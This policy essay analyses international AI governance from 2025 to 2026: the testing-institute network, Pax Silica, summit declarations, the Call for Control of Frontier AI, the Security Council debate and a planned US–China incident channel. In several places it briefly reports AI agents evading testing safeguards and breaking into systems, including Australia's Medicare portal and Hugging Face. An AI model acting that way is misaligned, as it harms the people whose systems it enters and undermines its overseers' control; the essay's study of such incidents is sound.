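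In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to work on voluntary standards, test models for national security risks, and defend American companies against unnecessary foreign regulation. The network also dropped "safety" from its name. After talks in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a change in the network's mandate as well as its name.

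CAISI has stayed in the network and now works there mainly on methods. The members have agreed on a list of good practices for automated evaluations, in which software runs and scores the tests, and on a list of open questions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, announced this in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. NIST credited CAISI with founding the network in November 2024, seven months before the centre had that name. The Trump administration evidently sees the network as an American achievement worth claiming, even though Biden's officials launched it.

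CAISI does similar work for American customers. NIST lists an agreement for CAISI to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, evaluate AI before purchase. It also lists guidance on the statistics of evaluations and a study of current practices for monitoring AI systems after release. None of this work gives the network access to a company's models or records.

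This cooperation probably survived the end of US support for shared governance partly because it commits the United States to nothing. Members can agree on how to measure whether a model helps with a cyberattack without agreeing on how much help is too much or what to do about it. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* presents the new focus as a way to build trust and support "confident adoption" of AI, an aim the Trump administration shares. If foreign governments accept similar tests, American companies may also benefit by having fewer national requirements to meet.

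The network's membership probably also helped make it acceptable to the United States. China and Russia are not members, so the fear of authoritarian influence that the United States raised at the UN hardly applies. The members are technical agencies, and each can ignore a result it dislikes.

Measurement and governance overlap, however. A rule that applies to models above a certain level of capability needs an agreed way of measuring that level, and EU regulators could use the network's methods when they enforce the AI Act. The United States objected to the UN panel partly because its reports might lead to rules. The network's work might lead to rules in the same way, but the United States helps to write the network's methods.

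The network's survival is also weak evidence of US commitment to it. By late 2025 the United States had given up the leadership, and it apparently took no part in two of the three joint tests. CAISI's role resembles that of a standards committee member. That role is useful to the other members but much smaller than the Biden administration had planned.

### The Declaration on AI Opportunity

The Trump administration has put more diplomatic effort into Pax Silica, a group of governments that coordinates the supplies AI depends on, including chips, minerals and energy. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists the founders as the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They signed the first declaration in Washington in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories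 by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

At Pax Silica's second summit, on 25 and 26 June 2026, a larger set of 35 governments signed a separate text on AI policy, formally titled the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, called it the Declaration on AI Opportunity. Japan, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed as members of Pax Silica. Estonia signed on the day it became an observer, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Foreign Minister Tsahkna*, 2026). Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that Bahrain signed without being admitted to the group.

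The EU's position on the AI text is less clear. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) says that the Commission signed the supply-chain declaration for the EU, but does not mention the AI text. The Commission enforces the AI Act, so it would have had reason to be careful about a call for lighter regulation.

The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs is about a page long. The signatories "aim to champion" regulation that favours growth, "plan to deepen" cooperation on energy, minerals and chips, and "will also explore" exporting AI technology together. They also hope to attract private investment in data centres and widen access to computing power. The statement requires no reporting on these aims, and no body reviews them, so a government could sign and then pass a strict AI law without breaking any promise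 that another signatory could enforce.

This was deliberate. At the summit, Helberg promised "Not another international bureaucracy", according to ANI's *US announces PaxPass to streamline the movement of critical AI goods*. He had earlier told the Financial Times that Pax Silica would help shape an alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact, the agreement that led to the scientific panel, according to Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026). IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, went further and dismissed global governance of AI as a "myth". He said people were pursuing it at the UN and at the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a body China has promoted.

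Helberg argues that countries waste money when each tries to build every layer of AI technology for itself. He thinks they should specialise and rely on trusted partners, which he calls "innovation sovereignty". The argument is partly persuasive, since few countries could build their own advanced chips or frontier models at any price. But countries that follow his advice will depend mostly on the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees Pax Silica as the front end of an effort to promote American technology abroad.

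That dependence had consequences in the same month, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). A State Department representative saw no conflict between protecting critical technologies and the aims of Pax Silica. The restriction may well have had good security reasons, but a partner government that disagreed had no body to take the matter to, because the partners had not created one.

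In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Jeffrey Bean of the think tank ORF America defends the group's loose structure. He acknowledges the criticism that Pax Silica is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it has produced few tangible results. He still considers it the group of governments best placed to advance US technological leadership, a goal he says both American parties share. He also sees its flexibility as an advantage, because the United States can tailor its deal with each partner to that partner's strengths, which a treaty organization would struggle to do.

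Pax Silica has some interest in verifying the movement and use of AI goods. At the summit Helberg announced PaxPass, a system for checking and speeding up shipments of AI goods, with $50 million in US funding. Bean notes that its tracking data could help to enforce export controls. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has proposed a way to show continuously where its advanced American chips are and who is using them, with cryptographic records instead of periodic audits. If it works, outsiders could learn more about the use of those chips than they know about most data centres. But such a system checks the foreign buyers of American technology, so it would not have helped Australia find out what an American developer's agent had done.

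In November 2026 ten of the participants signed the San Francisco Declaration, a step towards a more permanent structure. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. In the declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces, they resolved to set up working groups. One of the five proposed groups is on the security and resilience of "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's term for AI. According to a footnote, the term refers to artificial intelligence for "some participants".

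The declaration is mostly about theft, illicit transfers and hostile control of technology and infrastructure. The ten governments did not mention AI agents that escape their developers' control, though a working group on security might one day examine dangerous models. The governments discussed what the working groups could deliver within six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). The announcement did not name the groups' members or give a date for a first meeting, according to VOA's *미한 등 10개국, ‘AI 공급망 보호’ 선언…5개 분야 실무그룹 추진*. China's foreign ministry responded by criticising "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI, as paraphrased in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

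### Four summit statements

Governments have also issued a non-binding statement at each of four AI summits, the first of which was held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. The United States has refused only one of these statements.

| Summit | United States | What the signatories agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Frontier AI could do catastrophic harm, and governments should study the risks together |
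| Seoul, May 2024 | Signed | Governments should define thresholds for severe risks and link their testing institutes |
| Paris, February 2025 | Refused | AI should be inclusive and sustainable, with wider access to it |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Voluntary projects should spread AI's benefits, skills and infrastructure |

The United States and China both signed at Bletchley, and the Seoul summit led to the network of testing institutes. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* reports that 61 countries signed the Paris statement, including China, India, Japan, Australia and Canada, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The United States wanted less governance, and Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government objected instead that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not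 deal adequately with national security, according to a spokesperson quoted by BusinessCloud.

The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, despite a prediction that it would stay out of that one as well. It is number 89 on the final list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), which has 92 endorsers (90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund). Earlier counts were lower because countries kept joining. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) gave 86 countries on 22 February and reported criticism that the text was too generic to protect the public.

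*75 Nations Sign the Delhi Declaration on AI* (Intelligibberish, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had told the same summit that the United States would "totally reject" global governance of AI. Signing the declaration was consistent with that position because the text repeatedly describes its projects as voluntary, endorses "industry-led voluntary measures" on security, and creates no body that could examine a company or a government.

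China, Russia and Iran also endorsed the New Delhi text. Earlier that month, the United States had cited the influence of authoritarian regimes when it opposed the UN panel. It is evidently willing to sign a document alongside such governments if the document gives them no decision-making power, whereas members of a standing body can shape what it does later.

The United States was more willing to take on a hard question in Seoul, where ministers said they would work out at what point a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without adequate safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready for Paris, but neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi statement contained such thresholds.

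## The September 2026 call for an international institution, and the US refusal

Governments never produced the capability thresholds they had promised in Seoul, but the idea returned in a more ambitious proposal in September 2026. On 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a statement asking UN members to explore an international institution for frontier AI. Two days later, at the Security Council, the United States rejected all global governance of the technology.

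### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The Finnish president's office published the text as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The call first asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. It then asks governments and regional organizations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Finally, it asks UN members to build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that would set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a defined level of what a model can do that triggers duties or consultations.

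The leaders pointed to recent cases in which AI systems had evaded testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems. Støre said he was also responding to worries from people at AI companies, according to the Turkish outlet Anews. The leaders did not ask for a slowdown, though several technology executives had asked for one days earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

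The proposal contains nothing resembling a tribunal. Standard-setting is the most familiar of the institution's three functions, and convening states is a newer one. If a developer built a model that could attack power grids without human help, someone would have to measure that ability and report it, and governments would then meet. The leaders did not say who would measure it or what the meeting could decide, but even a meeting without powers might give governments earlier warning than they get now.

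Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear inspectorate. The comparison suggests a more powerful institution than the text of the call does. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors into data centres or publishing a list of approved testers.

Hindustan Times (2026) points out that the statement creates no UN agency, sets no thresholds and establishes no mandatory testing regime. Governments would have to negotiate these. The leaders also left open how voting would work in the institution, who would pay for it, and whether it would cover military models. They demanded "mandatory" testing from companies, but only governments can make testing mandatory. This vagueness probably helped to attract endorsements, and it means that endorsing the statement commits a government to very little.

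Twenty-two leaders endorsed the Call at its launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call. The United States, China, Britain and France did not endorse it. The statement is still open to other leaders, but there is no sign that any have joined since the launch.

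Several endorsers are also close partners of the United States on AI. Australia and Singapore helped found Pax Silica, and Bahrain, Estonia and the United Arab Emirates signed the American statement in June favouring pro-growth regulation. They evidently think they can buy American technology and still want outsiders to check it.

Some critics thought the leaders had asked for too little. A year earlier, more than 200 public figures, including 10 Nobel laureates, had asked governments to agree on binding "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, with an independent body to enforce them. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reported, four months before that deadline, that no such agreement existed. The leaders' Call has no deadline or list of forbidden uses.

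Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thought the call for an international institution was the wrong demand. He said a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He argued that the EU and the US government could act immediately by enforcing existing European law and laws against hacking, with prison for executives or fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Spielkamp is right that using existing law is quicker, but a government can enforce its hacking laws only against intrusions it knows about, and Australia learned of the Medicare breach because OpenAI reported it. His plan also depends on prosecutors in the United States, where most of the executives live.

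### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France convened the Security Council to discuss AI and international security, and invited the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. The Council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member, but the United States can veto them, so the meeting was mainly a chance to state positions.

Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for international standards, "accurate and speedy" reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and companies to share information about them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), though OpenAI itself had taken twelve weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. Altman also said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

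Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a longer list of measures: agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to evaluate and verify what models can do, and an international system for reporting serious incidents. Much of this overlaps with the Call, including verification, which The Next Web describes as the demand the industry has resisted most consistently.

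The two companies have commercial as well as safety reasons to favour common standards. A single set of tests accepted everywhere would cost them less than dozens of national ones, and it would bind their competitors. Both men promised to slow down if they saw a threat, but ABC News noted that both companies had released new models in the week since the men called for a slower pace. Their support still helps the Call's backers, because the dangers are harder to dismiss as imaginary when the people building the systems describe them.

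Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, said governments should not accept the claim that developers are trapped in a race, because "the race is not a law of nature" but a result of the companies' own choices. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that he also urged governments to set binding international rules. Because the panel may not prescribe policy, his call for binding rules makes it easier for American officials to argue that the UN will not stop at assessment.

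Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, replied that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", Anews reported. "Superintelligence" is Trump's new word for AI. Kratsios said that dialogue at the UN or elsewhere must not drift towards global governance, and that governments should build their own expertise and institutions and cooperate by sharing best practices.

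The United States objects to a standing body with a say over American companies, but its refusal leaves room for some cooperation. In June Jacob Helberg, the official who runs Pax Silica, saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some issues, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). American officials were already discussing with allies how to coordinate responses to certain security threats.

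China supported global governance without endorsing the Call. The Irish Times reported that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted the UN to play an important role and governments to agree on a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". He also called for emergency response mechanisms. If consensus means that every government must agree, China could block any rule it disliked, so supporting the framework commits it to little. In the same speech, Fu attacked Pax Silica, without naming it, as an exclusive circle that forces countries to pick sides.

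Britain took a position close to that of the Call's endorsers. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, said that the executives were admitting that governments could not leave it to them to prevent disaster, and that "they are right". He promised to make AI central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies and to seek a single set of global standards (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). His predecessor, Yvette Cooper, had called for global rules in a July essay, in which she also wrote that Britain should expect less from Washington (The Next Web, *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' and calls for global rules*). If Britain did not endorse the Call, it was therefore probably not because it opposed the Call's aims.

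Four days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that governments should explore all options, including a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, and perhaps an institution to set common technical standards. States that join a framework convention first agree on general aims and a procedure, then negotiate detailed commitments in later agreements, as they did on climate change. This lets them start before they agree on the hard questions, such as where to set thresholds. The approach may have little appeal in Washington, because Trump decided in January to withdraw the United States from the UN framework convention on climate change.

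### Four American arguments and the replies

At the Council, Kratsios argued mainly on democratic grounds. "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf", he said, and other governments should do the same for their own people. Voters cannot remove an international official who regulates badly, as they can a legislator. At the New Delhi summit, the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) had already presented rejecting global governance as a way to achieve "real AI sovereignty".

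The reply is that a legislature cannot protect its people from a system it has no power over. Australia's parliament, for example, could require companies to report incidents but could not send inspectors into OpenAI's offices in California. Bengio told the Council that AI acting outside human control was a danger no state could contain alone, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, similarly argues that governments may be unable to protect their citizens from such risks unless they cooperate. Kratsios was also speaking of future laws. American companies still reported incidents like the Hugging Face attack voluntarily, as a member of Congress had complained.

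This shows a need for cooperation, but not for a new institution. National regulators could agree to warn one another and to accept one another's tests. Wyckoff (2025) argues in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Brookings Institution) that only networked and distributed cooperation can keep up with AI, and that governments should expand it instead of consolidating everything in one place. The United States could accept much of that while still objecting to a central body. But a network would still need access to the companies' records, and for American companies this would require American law.

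A second argument is that rivals could use an international body to gain influence over American technology. The US delegation made this argument in February, when it voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel. It applies more strongly to the proposed institution than to the panel, because the institution would set standards and might handle confidential information. If China had a seat, it could argue for rules that hurt American companies more than its own, or try to learn from the inspections how American models work.

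In a June essay, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share supply chains and deny them to adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. If such a coalition also agreed on common tests for frontier models, its members could have shared rules without giving China a vote. But it could not verify anything inside China, the only country besides the United States with major frontier developers. It would also differ from the body proposed in the Call, which is addressed to all UN members. The United States has not offered its democratic allies binding common rules either, so fear of China does not fully explain the refusal.

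After meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping on 24 September, Trump agreed to a channel for warnings about AI incidents but ruled out deeper cooperation. "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot", he said. Verification could reveal what American models can do, and shared standards might delay the leading country more than its competitors.

Bengio answered at the Council that the race threatens every nation, however much they distrust one another. A lead does not protect a country from losing control of its own systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, an American company, came from another American company. This is a persuasive argument for caution but a weaker one for an institution, because a country that leads "by a lot" can slow its own developers without anyone else's agreement, and at less risk than a country in a close race. Bengio's remark that the race is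 a choice is also a better reply to the companies than to Trump, who did not claim to be trapped but said he was winning and wanted to continue.

The last argument is that international control would hold back growth. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that Kratsios told the New Delhi summit AI would not bring a better future if it were subject to "bureaucracies and centralised control". Trump told the General Assembly that he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. If AI speeds up medicine and science as much as its supporters expect, a year's delay could lead to many preventable deaths.

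Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, replied that governments had to regulate nuclear technology to benefit from it and avoid the worst, and must now do the same with AI, according to Financial Express' *AI leaders warn UN over 'killer robots'*. The comparison can also be used to argue against regulating AI, since many supporters of nuclear power think that regulation made it slow and expensive to build, and that societies lost clean electricity as a result.

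A better reply is that a narrow rule need not slow most of the industry. The legal framework that Anthropic published with Amodei's essay would apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the basic steps of computer arithmetic) and either have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Independent evaluators would test their models for dangers involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could increase the other risks. A government agency could block a model, much as the US aviation regulator can stop an unsafe aircraft from flying.

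Anthropic's rules would not apply to small companies. One weakness is that they would slow the companies that Trump wants to keep ahead. Another is that Anthropic designed them mainly for the US government, so they are not evidence that an international body, which would have to satisfy dozens of governments, could act as quickly as a national agency. Such a body might do better if it only agreed on the tests and left national agencies to run them.

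### The domestic alternatives

Kratsios told the Council that the United States had "taken actions" to keep frontier AI advancing safely. A June 2026 order deals with government review of frontier models before release. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) agreed to a voluntary accord in which the companies promise internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

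A review before release could protect people abroad as well as Americans, because a dangerous model that the US government blocks does not reach foreign customers either. When a model is released, a foreign government can infer that Washington did not stop it. But it cannot tell which tests the reviewers ran, what they found or which risks they accepted unless American officials or the company share the results. The reviewers also work for the US government, which may judge the risks differently. For example, a weakness in the protection of a foreign health system might matter much more to that country than to an American reviewer.

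Reviews tied to release may also come too late, because a model can do harm while its developer is still using it only internally, as in the Medicare case.

Outside auditors could in principle cover internal use too. How much foreign governments learn from them will depend on what the auditors may examine and what the companies publish. The Australian and US governments could both read an auditor's published findings, but they would learn little from a confidential report to a company's board. Foreign governments also cannot hold a company to the accord if it ignores its auditors, though they can still apply their own laws to its products.

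Even without an international institution, foreigners could learn more under a binding American law than under either arrangement. Anthropic's proposed framework would require developers to release a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents to a US agency within 15 days. If that period had started when OpenAI's security team documented the Medicare intrusion on 12 August, the agency would have known by 27 August, two weeks before Australia did. The Australian government would still have depended on the agency to inform it.

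### The Paris meeting and the G20

France had not joined the Call in September, but took up much of its content in November. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron held a meeting, partly online, with about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers. The leaders of eight other countries and Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48. The list of participants included no official EU representative.

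Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the resulting text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. All of them except France had endorsed the September statement. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part without signing. Ten companies also signed, and Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists them as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Macron wrote that the meeting had secured commitments "from everyone", as translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), which overstates the result because some participants did not sign.

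The Paris text is more detailed than the September one about what companies should do. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, support independent evaluation, and build ways to shut models down. Evaluators should look for both misuse and loss of control, and non-sensitive results should go into a public directory. If companies keep these promises, a government without its own testing institute could look up evaluators' findings. Google and Meta have promised outside audits at home under the White House accord but have not joined this commitment to publish results in a common form.

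Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency specified no timetable or penalties. The signatories agreed to build a framework for cooperation, and published summaries of the text mention no new institution. The Paris Call therefore develops the first two requests of the September statement but not the third, which the United States had most clearly refused. Bessent's presence suggests that Washington is willing to listen to such discussions, at least outside the UN.

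Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in November that he would put AI at the forefront of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, drawing on the expertise of the British AI Security Institute. Unlike the Paris signatories, the G20 includes both the United States and China. But it works by consensus and has no permanent staff to test a model or investigate an incident. If Britain wants American agreement to common standards, it will probably have to present them as technical measurements that each country applies for itself, as the network of testing institutes has done. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took a similar position after the Paris meeting, supporting closer exchanges on risk assessment but saying that states could monitor models in different ways.

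Norway will also make the safety of frontier AI its main priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). The leaders of six of the eight Nordic and Baltic countries, all except Lithuania and Sweden, endorsed the Call at its launch, so Norway will mostly be working with governments that already agree with it. There is no sign that any government has yet put a resolution to the UN to begin negotiating the institution.

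## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In the same week that the United States rejected a global institution for frontier AI, it agreed with China to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The agreement came out of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September 2026. It is the Trump administration's only new arrangement on AI risk with China, its main rival, and it involves no international body.

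Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start talks on AI. Biden's officials had held a round of AI talks with China in Geneva in 2024, but these would be the first under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said the United States wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race. Trump thought the United States was well ahead, but the talks went forward despite this disagreement.

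### Two accounts of one agreement

The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), and each government published its own account instead. The White House wrote in its fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), that the countries had "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, and would hold the next exchange by November. It wrote only that they had "agreed to establish" a channel for incidents, so in September the channel was still just planned.

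China's foreign ministry gave the same subject and month but called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the incident channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications.

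The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Trump prefers it because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". Chinese state media have not used the term consistently. When the US treasury secretary spoke about the dialogue in November, the state news agency Xinhua called it a dialogue on "artificial intelligence" (Shi and Liu, 2026, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*).

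The two names probably do no harm as long as both governments mean the same technology. But many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people. Without a published definition, an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident with an ordinary AI agent could say the channel did not cover it.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads US relations with China, gave the fullest American account in a speech in New York on 10 November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the text, which the Treasury released. Bessent expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. He also said they were setting up a direct channel so that either could promptly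 alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models.

This puts the duty to warn on the country the model comes from. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's servers, Washington would have to tell Beijing, which might not otherwise find out. The duty is less clear for models that anyone can download, as many Chinese ones are. If a criminal in a third country used a copy in an attack, the Chinese government might know no more about it than the victim did.

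Bessent was describing American expectations more than an agreed agenda, since China's public summary in September had not listed testing or human control as areas of work. He also cautioned that "our interests will not always coincide", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. It is unclear whether officials also held the AI dialogue session due that month. China's commerce ministry announced that the new US–China Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Neither government is known to have announced a meeting of the AI dialogue.

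The most specific result of the Shenzhen meeting concerned military AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. China's foreign ministry said Xi had called for the two countries to prevent AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control, but it described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

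Bessent's wording leaves the scope uncertain. He first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A ship's defence system that selects and fires at incoming missiles by itself would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. In 2024 Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment, to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published it. Either side could more easily deny the broader 2026 agreement.

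### What a working channel needs

Two days after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) noted that he had given no start date for the channel and no details of how the governments would handle alerts. For a warning to reach Beijing in time, an American company would have to tell the US government, officials there would have to judge the incident serious enough to report, and someone in China would have to understand the message and pass it on.

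Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require their main AI companies to report serious incidents. In the United States, California's 2025 frontier AI law requires large developers to report certain critical safety incidents to a state agency, but there is no federal equivalent. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. Its rules would probably cover an attack on a Chinese company's network, but may not cover a Chinese company's AI agent attacking someone abroad.

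The governments would then need to agree on what triggers a warning, and they have published no threshold. Triolo suggested that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one into Australia's Medicare portal would meet Triolo's test if it happened in China, but probably not Chan's. A low threshold gives earlier warning but could produce so many alerts that officials stop paying attention, while a high one may delay the warning until after the damage has occurred.

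Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The distinction matters because an accident can look like an attack from the outside. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that without shared criteria and an understanding of how to respond, one government could misread a technical event as an attack. A government that promptly told the other that nobody had ordered an intrusion might prevent retaliation, if the other side believed it.

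Judging such a message would take technical staff, who Triolo thinks could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. The United States already has CAISI, its centre for testing models, but neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the officials known to have worked on the dialogue at the highest level are Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. Both work mainly on economic policy.

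Sensitive information is a harder problem, because a useful warning might include which systems an agent had entered, how it got in and how to stop it. Those details could reveal a weakness in the victim's defences and some of what the model can do. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect such information. Chan suggests starting with technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details, though he warns that distrust could hinder even those. The governments have published no rules on what an alert must contain or who may use it.

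A route to national leaders is the part of the channel closest to existing. Sisson says that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. But this route depends heavily on two people. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries were "never going to have a problem" while the two of them were in power. A telephone line is also little use if one side will not answer, as happened in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

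Competition over technology could also interrupt the contacts. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including access through computing power rented abroad. Mint reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The Treasury also leads the dialogue with China, which China might suspend to protest such restrictions.

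### The Incidents at Sea agreement

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The Incidents at Sea agreement is a closer precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in May 1972, after years of their ships and aircraft harassing one another and sometimes colliding. For the United States it was an executive agreement, not a treaty.

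The 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement required ships watching the other side's fleet to keep far enough away to avoid a risk of collision. It barred commanders from simulating attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. Each government also promised to broadcast warnings, usually three to five days in advance, of actions on the high seas that would endanger ships or aircraft. After a collision or another incident, the navies exchanged information through their attachés in Moscow and Washington.

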